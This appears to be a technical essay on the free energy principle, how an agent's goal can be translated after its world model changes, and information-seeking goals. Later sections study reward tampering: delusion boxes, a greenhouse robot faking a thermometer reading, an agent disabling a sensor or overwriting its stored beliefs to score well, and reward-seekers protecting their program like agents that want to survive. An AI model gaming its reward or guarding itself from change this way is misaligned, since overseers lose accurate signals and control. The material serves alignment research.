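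Both descriptions are consistent with the same colony because the correction terms account for the difference between them. The noise has constant strength on the logarithmic scale, but on the scale of cells it grows with the colony, so the equation above needs an extra term. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that Friston's original argument assumes that $\Gamma$ and the matrix responsible for circulation are constant, whereas in general nonlinear systems they vary from state to state. Assuming constant noise here amounts to choosing the logarithmic scale, a choice based on what the biologist knows about how bacteria multiply.

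### The dispute over beliefs

For a system with low surprise to count as an agent with beliefs, the principle also needs a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states that separates the system's internal states from the external ones. Given the state of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a cell, it might be the membrane. Friston argued in 2013 that the internal states of such a system must appear to encode a belief about the external states that equals the exact Bayesian answer.

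Biehl, Pollock and Kanai broke the argument into six steps and found errors in several. Friston had described the blanket in terms of which parts of the system act directly on which others, while later papers described it in terms of statistical independence. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai show that neither description implies the other, using systems of four variables, one for each kind of state. In one of these systems, the internal and external variables never act on each other directly but remain correlated when the blanket is held fixed.

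Biehl, Pollock and Kanai prove by counterexample that the belief Friston's argument needs may not exist. Where it does exist, Friston inferred that its KL divergence from the Bayesian answer is zero because a certain slope of that divergence is zero. But the slope has to be zero everywhere, so the divergence is constant with respect to the internal and active states, and the constant can be any size. Biehl and colleagues construct systems in which the supposed belief is arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer. For such a system, a low free energy would be weak evidence of what the internal states represent.

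Later versions of the principle read the belief from the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai accept that their counterexamples don't apply to these versions, but note that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket alone. By the data-processing inequality, the actual internal states can't carry more information about that belief than the blanket does, so it's unclear why one should attribute the belief to them. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also stress that their critique doesn't apply to agents designed to minimise free energy.

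In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) test the later versions on the simplest systems that could satisfy them, which are linear, with weak connections and random noise. These systems meet both the blanket condition and the required absence of certain circulating flows only within a very narrow range of parameters. In that range, perception and action must be symmetric, which they usually aren't in living things.

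Aguilera and colleagues also find a problem with inferring a system's actual behaviour from its average behaviour. The principle describes the average flow at a given state of the blanket, over all the times the system is in that state. A swinging pendulum passes its lowest point equally often in each direction, so its average velocity there is zero, although it is moving every time. Similarly, an average flow towards lower free energy may not predict where a particular system will go next, because it leaves out the system's history. Some proponents had already retreated to the claim that the Bayesian reading holds "only in expectation". Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which doesn't explain what any single organism does.

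### Replies, and a version based on paths

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to the first critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). The second drew several comments. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the flow of a system's most likely state, but say the critics misread the roles of surprise and free energy, especially regarding their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds the derivations he discusses largely correct. He concedes that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths will restore the principle's explanatory power.

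Friston and colleagues also set out a version based on paths rather than states, where a path is the whole course of a system's states over some period. They call the surprise of a path its *action*. If one ignores a term that they drop for simplicity, the action is smallest for the path the system would take without noise. This removes part of the dependence on coordinates, because under the Stratonovich convention they use for random fluctuations, the ordinary rules of calculus apply when one changes variables. The noise-free path of the bacterial colony therefore leads to 1,000 cells on either scale, even though the most probable state differs between the two.

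The entropy of the paths still depends on the description, because it grows with the logarithm of the noise strength. Changing the unit changes the entropy by the same amount for every path, but switching to a scale where the noise varies with the state changes it by different amounts for paths through different regions.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) comes closest to a coordinate-free formulation. It describes beliefs as points on a curved surface using information geometry, the field that includes the Fisher metric, and draws on gauge theory, which physicists use to handle arbitrary choices of description. But it also treats the free energy principle as the counterpart of maximising entropy under constraints, and Jaynes showed that maximising entropy for continuous quantities requires a reference measure.

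The free-energy principle's foundations were still unsettled in 2026. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines the Markov blanket on paths, and notes that a system with such a blanket doesn't generally have one in its steady-state density. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering account, still lists a steady-state density and a blanket among the principle's conditions. A robot built to satisfy the second definition may therefore not satisfy the first.

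### Whose model is it?

When a belief is exact, free energy equals surprise, so any probability is the minimum free energy of some model. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy in noisy permutation networks* (2026) uses this to rewrite three probabilities from a theory of consciousness as free energies, and calls the step an exact change of coordinates that adds nothing by itself. Hafner and colleagues similarly note that one can "trivially" describe any system that has settled down as minimising a KL divergence, by choosing the distribution it settled into as the target.

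Friston and colleagues largely agree. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no help in learning to throw a ball. To predict what a particular creature will do, a researcher has to specify a generative model for it, and they regard the choice of model as the falsifiable theory. The strong claim is thus compatible with every world model and can't be used to choose between them. An agent that has lost its goal in an ontological crisis can't recover it by learning that it will minimise surprise, because whatever it does for long enough will count as unsurprising.

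*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) computes a free energy for spots that form and divide in a simulated chemical reaction. It uses one measured quantity as the hidden state and two others as the observations, and fits straight-line relations with normally distributed errors. The paper does not claim that the spots compute this free energy, because the equations of the reaction contain none of these quantities. A researcher who picked a different hidden state could get a different free energy for the same spots.

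## How a goal about objects can be translated into a new model

One premise of the argument for information goals is that an object-level goal is lost when a better model drops the objects the goal refers to. If the new model only relabels or refines the old states, the agent can give each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. If the agent instead replaces its model, there is no exact correspondence between old and new states, but it may be able to find an approximate one.

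### De Blanc's map between two models

To carry a utility function $U_0$ from an old model to a new one, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives each new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $r$. The agent then scores a new state by its average old utility:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r).$$

He suggests that in practice, programmers could define the utility function on one model they understand and have a program translate it to a family of other models before switching the agent on.

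De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structures, $\phi$ should match their states exactly, and if the structures are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact. He thinks the nearly identical case is the important one, because two models of the same reality ought to resemble each other.

To measure how well a map does this, he adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. Each model can then simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of a step to the right in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, taking the step there, and translating the result back.

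Let the matrix $T_i^x$ hold model $i$'s probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A_i$ hold its probabilities for percepts. De Blanc chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ adds up one KL divergence for each column, and so for each state. (The formula he prints has an extra matrix in both percept terms, which makes their dimensions disagree. His text describes the version above.)

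### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, a method called hill climbing. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best of ten runs gave the following $\phi$:

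| New cell | Old cell | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end because the two models correspond exactly there. The map is much less exact in the middle of the corridor. If the agent steps right from the new cell 3, it certainly reaches cell 4, but the old model's simulation of this step gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, a discrepancy of 1.47 bits. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds at the two ends, but the new cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time.

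In the old model, cell 4 was both the right end of the corridor and three steps from the left end. In the new model these are different cells, and the old utility function doesn't determine which one the agent should care about. De Blanc concedes that standing one step short of the right end is somewhat plausible, since the corridor is longer than expected. His method rules this out because the agent can see the ends. Mapping the new cell 4 only to the old cell 4 would predict that the agent sees the right end there, and the KL divergence for that mistake is infinite. If the programmers had chosen the old cell 4 because a plant three steps from the left end needs watering, the agent would now wait in the wrong place.

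De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It covers only finite models that share the same sensors and actions, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and an agent that gets new sensors.

The formula has two further weaknesses. Suppose two rooms look the same, each has a door to the other, and an agent values the eastern one. Swapping the rooms leaves every matrix unchanged, so a map that swaps them scores the same as one that doesn't. The agent could end up valuing the western room even if its new model were an exact copy of the old one. The formula also gives every state equal weight. If the new model splits one cell into ten that behave identically, errors about that cell count ten times in the terms for simulating the new model, which can change which map is best. Weighting each state by how often the agent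 visits it would prevent this, but the weights would depend on the agent's behavior.

### Goals that add up features

An exact translation is simpler when the goal is a weighted sum. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a person who judges an AI system's behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. Suppose the person awards 3 points for each tidy room, and the system's model has separate features for a tidy kitchen and a tidy hall. The number of tidy rooms is the sum of these two features, so the system can award 3 points for each and always reach the same total.

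In general, let $\lambda$ be the list of the person's features, $R$ their values, and $\mu$ the list of the system's features. If $\lambda = L\mu$ for some matrix $L$, then

$$\langle \lambda, R\rangle = \langle L\mu, R\rangle = \langle \mu, L^{\mathsf T}R\rangle,$$

so $L^{\mathsf T}R$ is the same goal in the system's terms. As in de Blanc's method, the map runs from the new description to the old one, and the values travel the other way. Lang and Forré want to infer the values from the person's feedback, so they also require the translation to fit what the person believes on seeing the system's behaviour. Their work is theoretical, and their suggestion that large AI models could supply suitable features is preliminary.

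### Finding what the old terms referred to

De Blanc's program compares whole models. Another approach is to ask what a particular word in the old goal referred to. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warmth rather than conclude that real warmth doesn't exist and that there is nothing left to value. Its default rule is that if X turns out to be made of Y, one should feel about Y as one felt about X.

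The rule is harder to apply when the old concept covered several things. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, they would have to decide whether both still count. Sometimes the old concept referred to nothing, as when somebody believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that caloric made warm things good. Arbital advises against looking for the closest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. The person can instead go back to the good feeling they had about warmth before the theory and apply that to moving particles. A machine whose only goal is a formula about caloric has nothing similar to go back to, unless its designers also gave it some record of what they meant.

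Arbital presents the rescue as a choice. A person can consistently come to value moving particles or stop caring about warmth altogether, so consistency is no reason to prefer either. The argument for the rescue is that it would not be sensible to end up valuing nothing, and it is aimed at people who are still undecided. An artificial agent will follow whichever rule its designers wrote.

LessWrong's article on the diamond-maker suggests ways to translate the goal of making diamond into a new model. The designers could restrict the agent to models in which a program can trace causes, and define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. They could also describe diamond as units that each bind to four similar units, and search every new model for a match. Either method might return several candidates, in which case the agent should ask its programmers. But then it has to find the programmers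 in its new model, and it may have defined them in terms of atoms too. The first method could also fail if the agent believes that a distant superintelligence may be simulating agents like itself, because the superintelligence could become the most probable cause of the pictures.

Even if the search succeeds, a question of value may remain. LessWrong compares the diamond-maker's doubt about carbon-14 to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but a chimpanzee has only some of the parts of a human mind. Defining "person" in terms of those parts answers the moral question, even if unintentionally. The question will probably arise early because, according to LessWrong, an agent is likely to find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

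### Scoring in the old model for ever

An agent could avoid translation by judging outcomes with its old model. The diamond-maker described on LessWrong does this in an extreme form, since it can only consider universes made of classical atoms. According to LessWrong, it acts exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but gives every universe made of quarks the same utility. Both agents care only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

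In a less drastic version, the agent predicts its percepts with its best model, then feeds them to the old model and computes utility from the old model's conclusions. Suppose the corridor agent does this and takes three steps right from the left end. It is now in the fourth of five cells and sees neither end. According to the old model, it must be at the right end, where seeing neither end has probability zero. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the utility is undefined.

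The designers can prevent this by allowing for errors in the old model, but that model was never meant to describe five cells, so the agent interprets the extra cell as whichever error they included. If the old model includes an occasional faulty reading, the agent concludes that it is at the right end and that its sensor has failed. It then has no reason to take the fourth step, because it already has the full score. If the old model includes an occasional failed step instead, the agent concludes that it is in the third cell and walks on to the real end.

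### Concepts that every suitable model must contain

Some concepts may not need a search, because any good enough model has to contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee this. A *latent variable* is something unobserved that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may have quite different latents, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. In an ontological crisis, Alice's model can stand for the agent's old model and Bob's for its new one.

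The theorem starts from two assumptions about a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas:

- Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- In each model, the latent accounts for everything that connects the two observations, so that they are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

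Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. This condition is called *redundancy*, and a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. It can be worked out from any portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about another.

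Redundancy is sufficient because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, yet Alice can compute her latent from either and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever he chooses.

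The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails was more common, and it is nearly always the same in both batches. Someone who sees one batch is on average only 0.058 bits uncertain about the median of the other. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is then uncertain about the median by at most about 0.12 bits.

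If an agent's utility depends only on a natural latent, the agent can compute its old utility exactly from the new model's latents. De Blanc's temperature goal would meet this condition, at least for a gas in equilibrium. A goal about the position of one particular atom wouldn't, because that position can't be inferred from the rest of the gas, and a new model might contain nothing like it. The robot's goal of sorting minerals meets the condition if either half of a rock is enough to identify the mineral. Whether something is a natural latent doesn't depend on how important it is. A serial number stamped on both sides of a box is a natural latent of the two sides, but one stamped on only one side isn't.

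The choice of observations matters too. You can learn that a particular stone is diamond from any of its fragments, but you can't learn the total amount of diamond in the universe from any one place. A diamond-maker would have to apply the concept to each stone and add up the results. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, both observations must determine some shared quantity and be independent given that quantity.

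### When the two models make different predictions

An agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better, so the two models can't make all the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about the two observations. If classical and quantum physics make the same predictions about two portions of warm gas, temperature can be translated from one theory to the other, even though the theories predict different heat capacities near absolute zero.

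However, close agreement between agents' predictions isn't enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, so the output equals the input. Another is almost certain that it is broken, so the output is unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second agent's is empty. The errors in both cases are around a billionth of a bit.

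So 50 bits of evidence, a small amount compared with the length of the message, could deprive an agent of the concept its goal refers to. Commenters on the post doubted that this was a flaw. One compared it to researchers drastically changing their concepts after a short paper reports an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. If the channel is broken, an agent whose goal was to deliver messages has lost something in the world as well as in its model.

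The post also offers a partial fix, in which each agent can construct its latent in a standard way, by redrawing each observation at random given the others. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they contain, but for any given value of the latent, the agents' predictions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, but calls it mediocre because it grows with the number of observations.

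*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a different approach for an agent that is unsure which of several theories is true. The agent averages the theories' predictions and looks for a latent that remains natural when the theories' weights change slightly. The post proves that such a latent is approximately natural under each theory, so the agent could define its goal by that latent before knowing which theory is true. The guarantee is weak for theories the agent considers unlikely, because the error bound for each theory is the average's error divided by the theory's weight. If the average has an error of 0.01 bits and the theory has a weight of 1%, the bound is 1 bit. A theory that nobody has thought of yet has no weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

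### The choice of a measure of distortion

Jessica Taylor's objection applies to all attempts to find the best approximate map.

Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks the ideal change of theory would be a refinement, which adds detail and leaves the old structure intact. Real changes in physics have not worked like that, so any translation has to distort the old concepts somewhere. One could define a measure of the distortion and choose the translation that minimises it, as de Blanc does. But Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

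The change from Newton's physics to Einstein's illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent that believes in Newton's physics wants people to be happy for as long as possible. In relativity, clocks that move relative to each other measure different amounts of time, so the agent has to decide which clock to use for measuring the happiness. At the speed of an airliner, the clocks differ by less than one part in a trillion, so either choice would be acceptable under any sensible measure of distortion. At 87% of the speed of light, a moving clock runs at about half the rate, so somebody who lives for 80 years by their own clock lives for about 160 by the clocks at home. An agent that uses the clocks at home can double its score by putting happy people on fast spaceships, whereas one that uses each person's own clock gains nothing by it. The agent can't use everyday experience to choose between the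 two translations, because they differ noticeably only in extreme cases, which an agent that maximises its score has a reason to seek out.

One possible reply is that the failure to find a good general method so far is weak evidence that none exists. Another is that a measure isn't always needed. Natural latents provide an exact translation when their conditions hold, and in the corridor, anyone who requires the agent's view of the right end to match will get the same goal. Pärnpuu also argues that ontology identification covers many problems that differ in difficulty and call for different methods, so the hardest cases in physics don't necessarily show that the easier ones are hopeless.

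A translation could also leave some cases undecided. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant doubts that every case must have a true answer, such as whether a diamond is the same one after somebody takes it apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule. The other side of the exchange asks how anyone could then guarantee that a system is safe. An agent might treat undecided cases as forbidden or ask people about them, but somebody has to choose that rule too.

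These replies make the choice matter less, but they don't remove it. Arbital's account of rescuing a goal already treats this choice as a value judgment. If that is right, Taylor's objection counts against any claim that the new model alone determines the translated goal, but designers can still build a translator if they are willing to state a preference.

### Information as a tool for translation

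De Blanc's method and the theorem about natural latents both measure errors with KL divergence or entropy. These quantities help choose or test a map, but the agent's goal is still to reach the right end of the corridor or a set temperature. Making the same quantities the goal gives different results, even in the corridor.

Suppose an agent wants information and doesn't know which cell it is in, with every cell equally likely. It can look around, or it can open a box that holds a red, blue or green ball with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

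| Model | Looking around | Opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| Four cells | 1.50 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Five cells | 1.37 bits | 1.49 bits |

When the agent learns that the corridor has five cells, it switches from looking around to opening the box. This is defensible because a longer corridor has more cells that look alike. The agent's goal stayed defined without a map from the old model to the new one, but its ranking of the two actions changed. De Blanc's agent needed such a map, and it still wants to stand at the right end.

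The translated goal also does better when the new model refines the old one, as it did for the robot that sorts minerals. Its advantage is less clear when the new model replaces the old one. There may be no acceptable way to translate the goal, for example if it concerns the position of an atom and the new theory has no atoms, and then the agent cannot rank its actions at all. An agent that seeks information can always rank its actions, but its formula doesn't connect the new ranking to the old one.

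Translating a goal about objects depends on how the model describes the world, as information goals do. De Blanc's sum gives equal weight to each state, much as the entropy formula gives equal weight to each outcome, so splitting states can change the result. Natural latents don't depend on the labels of the observations, but they do depend on which observations the agent compares. However, designers can check a translated goal against the object they intended. If a poor choice of weights leads to the wrong map, they can notice that the agent is standing in the wrong cell, because they know which cell they meant. An information-seeker has no intended object to check against, and it is still pursuing its goal correctly when its ranking changes because its model has split some states.

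## What information goals assume about the agent's sensors and its own model

De Blanc mentions that an agent's goal needs no translation if it is defined entirely on the agent's percepts. A new theory changes what the agent thinks is causing its percepts, but not which percepts it can have. An information goal has this advantage when the agent computes it from its probabilities for percepts, but so does every other goal that depends only on percepts.

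### Reward signals survive too

De Blanc's example of such a goal is AIXI's. As Hutter defines it, AIXI receives a reward as part of each percept and tries to maximize the sum of the rewards, so a change of theory does not cause a crisis.

A reward signal survives a change of model in a stronger sense than surprise does. Suppose an agent watches eight coin tosses and records alternating heads and tails, starting with heads. If its reward is 1 for each heads, the total reward is 4 under any model of the coin. The surprise of the same record is 8 bits under a model in which the coin is fair, and 1 bit under a model in which the sides always alternate after a random start. When the agent switches models, the surprise is still defined but its value changes, while the reward stays the same. Either kind of agent may still rank its actions differently after the switch, because the new model predicts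 different records, but a reward-seeker gives each record the same score as before.

De Blanc was dissatisfied with rewards because a reward is only a proxy for the changes the agent's builders care about, and because the agent may try to manipulate the system that supplies it. For example, a greenhouse robot whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees can tape a hand-warmer to the thermometer and let the plants freeze.

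An information goal can also be criticized as a proxy, since a robot can learn a great deal about a greenhouse without keeping it warm. It is much less vulnerable to manipulation.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

To study manipulation, Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which can change the world's output before the agent observes it. They compared four agents with the same kind of beliefs as AIXI but different goals.

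| Agent | Goal | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The highest total reward | Makes it show the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | A chosen pattern of observations, as early as possible | Makes it show the shortest such pattern |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes it show a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many worlds as possible | Does not use it consistently |

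An agent can turn to the box without being certain that it exists. If a reward-seeker expects an average reward $\bar r$ from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1, it turns to the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. With an average of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeker turns to the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the real task takes ten steps and the box can show the right pattern in two, a probability above $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, is enough.

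The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program. The most it can learn by watching the output is that its world contains a box. Many possible worlds contain one, so the agent needs observations from outside the box to determine which of them it is in. The data-processing inequality leads to the same conclusion, since a program the agent already knows cannot add information to the signal it processes.

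Ring and Orseau present these claims as informal arguments rather than theorems. Their claim about the knowledge-seeker concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. Their analysis also assumes deterministic worlds. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau accepted that the 2011 agent's addiction to a noisy television could be called a kind of self-delusion. He also thought, though he wasn't certain, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot satisfy by faking.

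Aslanides ran a small experiment with a reward-seeking agent that could alter its own percepts. The agent searched its maze for the dispenser until a square that would let it modify itself came within its six-step planning range. It then went straight to that square. Afterwards every percept gave it the maximum reward, so it no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. A reward-seeker with a delusion box gets the full reward as long as its program stays intact, so the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. A knowledge-seeker must also protect its program, but it has to look for new observations too, because an intact agent may still have nothing new to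 observe.

However, an information-seeking agent can have reason to give up its program. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a bargain in which an agent gets an extremely high reward for making itself unable to act afterwards. An information-seeking agent that expects to learn 100 bits in the rest of its life should accept the bargain if it offers 101 bits now.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because only that agent behaves as its designers intended. Their argument is a good reply to de Blanc's worry about manipulation. It doesn't address his other objection, since an agent can pursue knowledge as designed and still do nothing its builders want.

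In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard instead suggests that an agent should judge the future using its model of the world, much as he would judge a tempting pleasure by its effect on his health and relationships. He admits that this requires an accurate model, because someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. His approach also brings back goals about objects, which a better model may not contain.

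### Gaining and losing sensors

De Blanc assumes that an agent's body gives it fixed lists of percepts and actions. Real machines get new parts, which can change what "my observations" means.

Suppose a robot has only a camera and can open one of two containers. A box holds a ball in one of four colours, and a tin holds a powder with one of eight smells, all equally likely. The powders look identical, so the robot expects to gain 2 bits from the box and none from the tin. After an engineer fits a smell sensor, the tin could provide 3 bits, and the robot might open it instead.

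The change in ranking is reasonable if the robot wants information about its whole environment and its model already included smells. If the model left out smells, the robot has to split each old hypothesis into several, and the old prior doesn't determine how to divide its weight among them. The tin is then worth 3 bits if the robot treats the smell as a hidden fact and 0 if it treats the smell as noise. The designers could instead tell the robot to count only information from its camera. Its ranking would then stay the same, but its goal would refer to a particular camera.

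Losing a sensor does more damage to a goal defined by reward than to one defined by information. If somebody cuts the wire that carries AIXI's reward, its goal refers to a quantity that no longer arrives, whereas an information-seeking agent can apply its formula to its remaining sensors. But an agent with an information goal may have a reason to disable some sensors itself. Suppose a surprise-avoiding agent has a thermometer and a hygrometer, each with ten equally likely readings that are independent of the other's. It receives 6.64 bits of surprise per step, and it can halve this by destroying the hygrometer.

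Naming the sensors in the goal doesn't prevent this, because a broken hygrometer that always shows zero also causes no surprise. The designers would have to count the surprise the hygrometer would have caused if it still worked, which depends on the greenhouse's humidity. The goal is then an object-level goal about humidity, which the agent must translate if its model changes.

### Copies

An agent that copies its program onto a second machine has two streams of observations. Suppose each copy wants information and can look into one container. A copy would gain 3 bits from container X and 2 bits from container Y.

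| Plan | Sum of the copies' gains | Information in their combined records |
|---|---|---|
| Both look into X | 6 bits | 3 bits |
| One looks into X, the other into Y | 5 bits | 5 bits |

Suppose an agent whose goal is to maximize "my information" is copied. If that means the sum of what each copy learns, both copies should investigate whichever question is most informative, but if it means what they know together, they should investigate different questions. The original agent never had to distinguish these quantities, because they are equal when there is only one observer. Once the copies see different things, their beliefs also differ, so "my model" no longer refers to a single set of probabilities.

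An agent can also create something to learn by copying itself. Suppose it makes 1,024 copies, puts them in identical rooms, and hides a different number behind each door. Every copy knows all 1,024 numbers but not which room it is in, so it gains 10 bits by looking behind its own door. Orseau argued that knowledge is hard to fake because the agent already knows whatever it puts into the environment. Here the agent does know everything it put there, and the only thing it learns is its own location.

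The 10 bits should count only if the goal covers facts about the agent's place in the world as well as facts about the world itself. Counting only facts about the world removes the incentive, but an agent also needs to know where it is, and it often learns this through ordinary exploration. Reward-seekers have a similar problem, because a designer must decide whose rewards to add up after the agent copies itself.

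### Beliefs as states of a machine

In the models that *Embedded Agency* calls traditional, an agent never has to reason about its own internal parts. But an agent that learns how computers work may realise that its beliefs are electrical charges in a memory chip. It can then change them without making any observations.

Suppose a chip stores an agent's probabilities for 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely, and the agent overwrites them so that one hypothesis, chosen at random, has probability 1. The divergence from the old contents to the new is 10 bits. The expected information gain is zero, because the random choice doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so an agent that plans with its own probabilities has no reason to make the change. But if its designers implemented the goal as a program that compares the chip's contents before and after each step, the agent earns 10 bits for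 overwriting them.

Either version needs a rule for reading the chip. If the agent moves to a machine that stores what it knows in the connection strengths of a neural network, the old rule fails because there is no list of probabilities to read. Somebody must decide which patterns of connections count as which beliefs. An information goal then needs translating much as the temperature goal did, although it is about the agent's own hardware instead of a room.

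Orseau and Ring warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent may behave very dangerously if it doesn't recognise that something outside it can alter its computer or memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, they ask whether a perfectly intelligent agent could detect false memories. The agent's only test is to work out whether it would have taken the actions in its record.

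An environment can pass this test by letting the record grow, cutting it back to an earlier point, and changing the last observation. The remaining actions are ones the agent would have taken, so the agent never notices that it has forgotten anything, and the environment can repeat the process forever.

The trick fails if the agent has a reliable watch, because the record is then too short for the time that has passed. The environment must instead invent a full-length replacement, including the agent's actions. Reward-seekers and prediction-seekers can settle into predictable behaviour, so some environments can deceive them any number of times. According to Orseau and Ring, no environment can keep doing this to a knowledge-seeker, because it can't consistently predict what the knowledge-seeker would have done. They add that an environment might still be able to use some rule to turn a true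 record into a false one that is equally consistent. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same.

An agent without a watch has only its present memory, and may not know how many steps it has lived through. To compute an expected information gain, it first needs to know how probable that memory is in each possible world. For an agent that only observes, in deterministic worlds, Orseau and Ring propose

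$$\rho^*(m) = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_q w_q \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t.$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of world $q$, and $q_t$ is the memory that world $q$ gives the agent at step $t$. The discount $\gamma_t$ gives less weight to later steps, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discounts. A discount is needed because infinitely many steps cannot all have the same weight.

The choice of discount affects what is worth learning. Suppose two worlds have equal prior weight, and the agent's present memory occurs only at step 1 in one world and only at step 10 in the other. If the discount halves at every step, the first world is 512 times as probable as the second, and looking at a clock gives an expected 0.02 bits of information. If the discount falls by 1% at every step, the two worlds are almost equally probable, and looking at the clock gives nearly 1 bit. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be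 no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

### Which model does the scoring

When an agent changes its theory, an information goal needs a rule for which model's probabilities go into the formula. The agent could use its model from before the change, its model from after the change, or a fixed model separate from both.

Suppose a robot can open either a drawer or an envelope, and all the possibilities within each model are equally likely. The envelope holds one of four cards, so opening it is worth 2 bits. The drawer holds one of two keys in the robot's present theory (1 bit), one of sixteen in a new theory (4 bits), and one of eight in the fixed outside model (3 bits). The robot would open the envelope under its present theory and the drawer under the new one.

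The table shows the value of adopting the new theory compared with keeping the old one, and the value of two other changes. In the first, a robot that has already read the card erases its memory and reads the card again. In the second, a robot that is 90% sure which of two keys is in the drawer, and will open the drawer anyway, first resets its belief to 50%.

| Change | Scored by the model held before | Scored by the model held after | Scored by the outside model |
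|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the theory with sixteen keys | −1 bit | +2 bits | +1 bit |
| Forget the card and read it again | 0 | +2 bits | 0 |
| Widen the prior from 90% to 50% | 0 | +0.53 bits | 0 |

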